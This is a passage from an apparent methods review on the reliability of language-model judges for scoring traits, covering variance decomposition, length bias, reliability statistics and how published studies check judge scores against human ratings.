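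*CyclicJudge* proposes rotating the judges so that each scores an equal share of the answers. The judges' offsets cancel in the average, and rotation takes the same number of calls as a single judge. The researchers tested this by repeatedly sampling five calls per question and comparing the results with the full panel's ranking. A single judge put the wrong model first in 51% of samples, compared with 20% for rotation.

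Rotating judges works well for averages over chatbots or groups of people, but it makes the scores of single texts less reliable. If a strict judge scores one diary and a lenient judge scores the next, the difference in strictness affects how the diaries rank. In the earlier D-study, rotation would lower the coefficient for one call from 0.50 to 0.42.

Safety ratings show a similar pattern. In Messing's analysis of 141 chatbot answers, differences in judges' strictness accounted for 44% of the variance of the average rating, judges' disagreements over particular answers for 17%, and prompt wording on its own for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using three judges, five prompts and eight runs would cut it by another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

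Messing also shows that conventional error margins become more misleading as the number of texts grows, because they narrow around one judge's average score, which may be far from other judges' averages.

Whether a component of variance counts as error depends on what a study is meant to measure. In *Machine individuality* (2026), language models rated a broad list of words, and the models' reactions to particular words made up 16.9% of the variance. The study treats this component as the models' individuality, but a researcher who wanted to measure the words would treat it as error.

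### Shared errors count as signal

The component for texts contains everything the judges have in common, including their mistakes. If all judges score long diaries as too extraverted, length makes their scores rise and fall together. Suppose 0.10 of the 0.50 for texts in the D-study comes from length and 0.40 from extraversion. The coefficient for four judges is still 0.75, but only 60% of the variance in their average reflects extraversion. If a better prompt removed the length bias, the coefficient would fall to 0.71 even though the scores had improved. A low effective number of judges is a sign of this problem, but calculating that number requires a criterion, which a generalizability study doesn't have.

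Kishore built a length bias into the simulated scores. Averaged over all models and prompts, the scores correlated at 0.88 with the average human score and passed the standard tests of agreement. The bias appeared only when Kishore checked whether the gap between model and human scores grew with length. It grew by 0.23 points on the six-point scale for each standard deviation of length.

Real judges show the same gap between reliability and accuracy. On a set of news summaries with expert ratings, Anand expanded the design from 10 articles and one judge to 50 articles and nine judges. The reliability coefficient rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

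A related problem arises when chatbots fill in questionnaires about themselves. A chatbot that tends to agree with any statement will give consistent answers to ten statements that all describe an extravert, so its extraversion score looks reliable. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) separates this tendency from the trait by comparing answers to statements worded in opposite directions. A judge that rates items about a writer could have the same tendency, so its items should also include statements worded in both directions.

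### Statistics that don't isolate the judge

Some researchers use older reliability statistics that need only one run of one judge and no human ratings. Zhu (2026) shows in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that these statistics can reflect the texts more than the judge. In the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists. The correct verdicts were known, and the judge got 4.7% of them wrong.

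KR-20, a measure of internal consistency for yes-or-no items, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have scored almost the same. KR-20 depends largely on whether the items on a checklist tend to occur in the same texts. In simulations with the same rate of judge error, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how much the answers differed. Even if the judge answers every question correctly, a checklist for assertiveness could have a low KR-20 because people who state a preference don't always defend it.

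Two other statistics, used for pass/fail decisions, are also below 1 for a perfect judge. The dependability index for a pass mark was between 0.54 and 0.68 for the correct verdicts. It compares squared distances from the pass mark and isn't the probability of a right decision. Livingston-Lewis accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.85 for the same verdicts, because it treats the ten items as a sample from a longer list and counts sampling variation as error. Zhu recommends calculating any such statistic on the correct verdicts as well. Traits have no correct verdicts, so the nearest substitute would be the consensus of several human readers.

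Generalizability coefficients also depend on how much the texts differ. If the researcher in the D-study scored only diaries by fairly sociable people, and the variance between texts fell from 0.50 to 0.20, the coefficient for one call would drop from 0.50 to 0.29 with no change in the judge. Similarity between texts probably lowered Yagubyan's figures too, since nearly all the answers in that study were good and scored around 9 out of 10. A fixed threshold such as 0.7 is therefore a poor test of whether a model can serve as a judge.

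### Personality scores

No study seems to have divided judges' Big Five scores among texts, judges, prompts and runs. The closest is *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), in which seven chatbots played people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms and described a workday. Three judges rated the descriptions on a clinical scale from 0 to 36. The assigned persona explained 89.5% of the variance, the chatbot 2.6% and the wording of the persona 0.6%, while 7.2% was unexplained.

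These shares describe the chatbots that wrote the texts, not the judges. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues averaged the three judges' scores before the analysis, so judge error isn't a separate component. The persona's share is also large because the personas differed so much, with average ratings of 0.4, 15.6 and 20.0. The judges agreed well on these descriptions, with an intraclass correlation of 0.90. In longer conversations, agreement fell from 0.83 after six turns to 0.69 after 18.

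An intraclass correlation between judges also divides score variance by source, with the judge as the only condition that varies. For the Kent State interviews, averaging the three models' direct domain scores would raise absolute agreement from 0.54–0.76 to 0.78–0.90. However, the models agreed with each other far less when given the reasoning prompt, so the prompt may matter much more for trait scores than it does in Kishore's simulation.

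In a full study, four judges could score two diary entries from each of 100 people, with three prompt wordings and two runs per wording. This would take 4,800 calls per trait. It would not require human ratings, but without them the researcher could not find the errors that all four judges share.

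## Human agreement checks in published trait studies

Studies that score traits with a language model usually check the scores against human ratings, often in an appendix. Most of these checks test whether one judge is good enough. Several published checks are too easy to use for choosing between two judges, which requires a test on which the worse judge would score lower. The traits checked range from the Big Five to chatbot habits such as verbosity.

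### People and judges on 25 chatbots

Juan Manuel Contreras carried out one of the most detailed checks of human agreement for *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. The study tests whether chatbots' questionnaire answers predict their behavior, so it needed good ratings of behavior. Each of the 25 chatbots answered 20 everyday prompts five times, for a total of 2,500 samples. The study's five traits came from the chatbots' own questionnaire answers and don't correspond to the Big Five.

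A group of 151 people recruited online rated 300 of the samples. After two practice items with feedback, each person rated six samples, so each sample received about three ratings. The raters used a five-point scale to agree or disagree with one statement per trait. The statement for guardedness was "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked."

Three judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored all 2,500 samples on the same statements. Their prompt also contained four calibration examples, which were invented answers that a person had rated. No judge rated chatbots from its own developer. Contreras took the median when three judges had rated a sample and the mean when only two had.

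| Trait | Among people | Among judges | People and judges, single samples | People and judges, chatbot averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Deference | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

The last column contains ordinary correlations, and the other columns contain intraclass correlations. The figures for people apply to the average of a sample's ratings, while those for judges apply to a single judge. Agreement on single samples, measured as an ordinary correlation, ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness.

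Noise in the human ratings explains why the judges didn't agree more closely with people about guardedness, but it doesn't explain their low agreement about deference. By Spearman's formula, even a perfect judge could correlate with the guardedness ratings at no more than √0.43, or 0.66, and the judges reached 0.60. For deference the limit is √0.20, or 0.45, but the judges reached only 0.14. Allowing for the judges' disagreement with each other about deference lowers the limit to about 0.34, which is still far above 0.14. Contreras suggests that what counts as deferring depends on conversational norms, which may differ between judge models.

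### Single texts and averages

Agreement was higher for chatbots' average scores than for single samples. For deference, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.38. Each chatbot's human average is based on a median of 37 ratings, so most of the error in individual ratings cancels out.

The study's headline figure is an average correlation of 0.51 across the five traits, between people's ratings of the 300 samples and the judges' ratings of all 2,500. When Contreras used only the judges' ratings of the same 300 samples, the average correlation was 0.58. With the same samples, an unusually cautious answer affects both the human and judge averages, which makes them more alike.

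A researcher who wants to rank chatbots can look at how well the judge agrees with human raters on each chatbot's average score, but one who wants to score individual diaries needs agreement on single texts. For example, if a chatbot adds warnings to most of its answers, a judge that gives all of that chatbot's answers a 4 for guardedness may match the human average perfectly, even though it doesn't distinguish the guarded answers from the open ones.

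Averaging also leaves only 25 data points. The guardedness correlation behind the headline figure was 0.63, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.84. It would be hard to distinguish this judge from one that used a different prompt and reached a correlation of 0.50.

The choice of samples also affects measured agreement. Contreras selected the 300 samples to cover all the chatbots and prompts, and the low, middle and high thirds of the judges' scores. A correlation of 0.45 between a judge's scores and human ratings in a random sample would rise to about 0.55 in a sample where the judge's scores were spread 1.3 times as widely. Contreras therefore warns that the single-sample figures apply only to this subset. The effect may be small here, because drawing evenly from the thirds doesn't widen the spread if they are equal in size, as they are unless many scores are tied.

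### Traits that are easier to see

People agreed most about guardedness and verbosity, and so did the judges. A reader can point to a missing answer or an unrequested disclaimer, but deference is harder to judge because the reader has to guess whether the chatbot had a different opinion. Contreras cites research by the psychologists Funder and Simine Vazire, which found that people's descriptions of themselves best match how others describe them for traits that are easy to observe and not strongly evaluative.

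Observability doesn't explain everything, though. People agreed least about responsiveness, yet the judges matched them fairly well on it. It can also be hard to tell in advance which traits are observable. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) scores how people behave when they work with an AI system. Human raters agreed relatively well on how specific users were about the evidence for an error, but hardly at all on how specific they were about the context of a task. According to the study, language models can reliably score only some of its traits.

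A good result for one trait is therefore weak evidence about another, and an average over traits can mislead. The 0.51 average in Contreras's study includes 0.63 for guardedness and 0.25 for deference. Similarly, a good result for a judge on extraversion would be weak evidence that it can score neuroticism.

### Why judges' verbosity ratings followed word count

The judges' average verbosity ratings of the 25 chatbots correlated at 0.87 with the average length of the chatbots' answers, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Contreras concludes that the judges' ratings were almost reducible to length, while people gave length only moderate weight.

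Much of this gap could be noise. The reliability of people's average verbosity ratings was only 0.31, so these averages couldn't be expected to correlate with anything above about 0.56. Dividing 0.44 by 0.56 to correct for this noise gives 0.79, which is not far below 0.87. The judges' averages contain much less noise because they rest on 100 samples per chatbot. People's verbosity ratings also correlated with the judges' at 0.53, close to the maximum of 0.56. But all these estimates are rough. The 95% interval for the 0.44 correlation runs from 0.08 to 0.73, so people may really have relied on length less than the judges did.

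Relying on length is also not clearly a mistake here. The statement for verbosity was "The AI provided more information than what was asked for." All the chatbots answered the same prompts, so those with longer answers probably did provide more unrequested information. Relying on length would be a bigger problem for single texts, because a long recipe may contain only what the user asked for and a two-line answer may include a needless warning. A researcher could test for this bias by checking whether judges and people still agree on answers of similar length.

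Contreras also found that two measures from language models can correlate more closely with each other than with people's ratings. The chatbots' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.04, without correction for testing five traits), and it remained after controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks. Like agreement between judges that share errors, this kind of agreement can't replace a human check.

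The study supports using this panel of judges to rank chatbots on most of the traits it tested. Every judge saw the four calibration examples, so the study can't show whether the examples improved the ratings. It reports human agreement only for the combined scores, so it doesn't show whether three judges were better than one.

### Pairs from the two ends of the scale

Some researchers, including Bhandari and colleagues, make the human task much easier. They steer a model's internal activations along directions called persona vectors, which correspond to traits such as evil or humor. A judge then scores the resulting text from 0 to 100.

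Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge for four traits. To check it, they showed two people pairs of texts in which the judge had scored one text below 20 and the other above 70. Both agreed with the judge on 91% of their pairs. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, used the same judge for six traits and paired texts that scored 10 to 30 with texts that scored above 80. Three people compared ten pairs per trait and agreed with the judge 92.8% of the time on average.

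These figures are well above the 50% expected from guessing. But a judge can pass such a check without being able to score texts in the middle of the scale, as this invented example for humor shows:

| Text | Human average | Careful judge | Crude judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| 3 | 35 | 32 | 45 |
| 4 | 45 | 46 | 65 |
| 5 | 55 | 57 | 35 |
| 6 | 65 | 63 | 55 |
| 7 | 85 | 88 | 85 |
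| 8 | 95 | 92 | 95 |

Both judges score texts 1 and 2 below 20 and texts 7 and 8 above 70. Pairing each low text with each high one gives four extreme pairs, and people would agree with both judges on all four. The careful judge also puts all six pairs of the four middle texts in the right order, but the crude judge gets three right, which is no better than chance. Its scores for the middle texts have zero correlation with the human averages.

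A check on extreme pairs can still rule out a bad judge. Even on these easy pairs, the two people in the study by Moskvoretskii and colleagues disagreed with the judge about humor 13% and 14% of the time. But the study also relied on the judge in the middle of the scale, which the human check left out. The researchers discarded texts that scored below 50 before calculating the persona vectors. Several of the effects they report for evil are average shifts of around ten points. The check covers shifts caused by a few texts moving from one end of the scale to the other, but these shifts could also come from many texts moving slightly in the middle.

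*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* includes mid-scale responses in its human check. Its coarse three-way labels come from a 0–100 scale, and the researchers kept only responses that scored below 30 or at least 70. For the human check, however, they drew 100 responses from the whole scale, roughly in the proportions the judge had produced. Four people who didn't know the scores chose one end of the trait or "hard to say". They saw a clear expression of the trait in 79% of the responses. The judge's recall was 0.82, so it missed 18% of the cases in which people saw the intended trait. A check limited to extreme pairs can't measure such misses, because a text that the judge wrongly puts in the middle never appears in a pair.

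### High correlations and lenient measures

A test set that covers the whole scale can still be easy. In the example with eight texts, the crude judge's scores correlate at 0.93 with the human averages, close to the careful judge's 1.00, because the four extreme texts dominate the result. Yet the crude judge is useless for the other four.

The human agreement check in *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) may have this weakness. The study steered a chatbot toward the high and low ends of each Big Five domain at four strengths. Three experts rated 200 responses from 1 to 5 without knowing the strengths, and GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored them with the same rubric. Each judge's scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.91, averaged over the ten ends of the domains. Both judges' average scores were within 0.01 of the experts'.

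The four strengths probably made the responses easy to tell apart, so a judge could do well just by noticing large differences. In a related test, the average score for "outgoing" rose from 23 to 98 out of 100 between the weakest and strongest settings. GPT-4.1-mini's correlations fit this explanation loosely. They were highest for "outgoing" and "nervous", where steering had large effects, and lowest for "dependable" and "self-interested", where it had small ones. But they ranged only from 0.88 to 0.94, and each is based on 20 responses. With so few, a correlation of 0.91 has a 95% interval from about 0.78 to 0.96.

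This check is good evidence that both models can recognize strong and weak expressions of these traits. It can't show which model is the better judge, or whether a different rubric would have worked better. Feng and colleagues don't report correlations between the experts, so it is unclear how much better the models could have done.

Other studies summarize agreement in ways that obscure the trait results. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots stay in character over more than 100 rounds of conversation. One of the researchers made 250 ratings to check the judge, and the overall Cohen's kappa was 0.65. Only 50 of the ratings concerned the Big Five. The others covered how well the chatbot stayed in character, the quality of its answers and whether it refused harmful requests. A refusal is much easier to recognize than a moderate level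 of openness, so the overall kappa may be higher than the kappa for traits alone. Because there was only one human rater, the check also can't show whether another person would have agreed with the researcher more than the judge did.

*Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) compares how well people agree with each other and how well they agree with a model judge. Two people rated 120 responses, and the study reports 94.8% agreement between them. Agreement between each person and the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was much lower, at 78.6% on average.

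These percentages appear to count ratings as agreeing when they are at most one point apart, which is a lenient standard. If people give 10% of texts a 1, 20% a 2, 40% a 3, 20% a 4 and 10% a 5, a judge that always answers 3 is within one point of the human rating 80% of the time. Its Cohen's kappa is 0, because it matches the human rating exactly no more often than expected by chance. Such percentages are hard to interpret without the distribution of the ratings.

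### What it takes to compare two judge designs

A researcher testing whether an anchored rubric works better than a bare trait name should use texts that cover the full range of the trait, with plenty in the middle, where judges are most likely to differ. The researcher shouldn't select texts by either design's scores, because a wide spread on one design's scores raises that design's correlation with human ratings more than the other's. Instead, human readers could roughly sort a larger set of texts beforehand, or the researcher could draw texts at random and add more from groups known to differ on the trait.

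Both designs should score the same texts. Suppose the scores from the two designs would correlate at 0.80 and 0.70 with noise-free human ratings, and correlate at 0.80 with each other. The researcher can pay for 900 human ratings, which are as noisy as the guardedness ratings in Contreras's study.

| Test | Expected difference in correlation | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 300 texts, three raters each | 0.07 | ±0.06 |
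| 60 texts, 15 raters each | 0.09 | ±0.12 |
| Separate sets of 300 texts, three raters each | 0.07 | ±0.12 |

Only the first test is likely to detect the difference, and only barely. The third needs 1,800 ratings but is no better than the second, because one set of texts may happen to be easier than the other. More raters per text make each human average more reliable, but more texts are a better use of the money here.

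Each text still needs at least two raters, and preferably three or more, so that the researcher can measure how well they agree. Without that figure, a correlation of 0.45 between a judge and the human ratings could mean that the judge is poor or that it is as good as the ratings allow. Ji and colleagues could interpret their checklist results because they had three annotators. A dependable human average for each text requires more raters. Given the agreement in Contreras's study, a reliability of 0.80 would take about 16 raters per text for guardedness and almost 50 for deference.

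Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiments on sentiment and toxicity meet most of these requirements. Among the trait studies above, only Feng and colleagues report human agreement separately for each of two judges, and those judges use different models but the same prompt.

Contreras released the responses and all the human ratings, so a comparison on traits could start from existing data. Scoring the 300 samples with and without the four calibration examples would take 600 calls per judge model and no new raters. The samples were selected partly using scores from judges that had seen the examples, which could slightly favor the version with examples.
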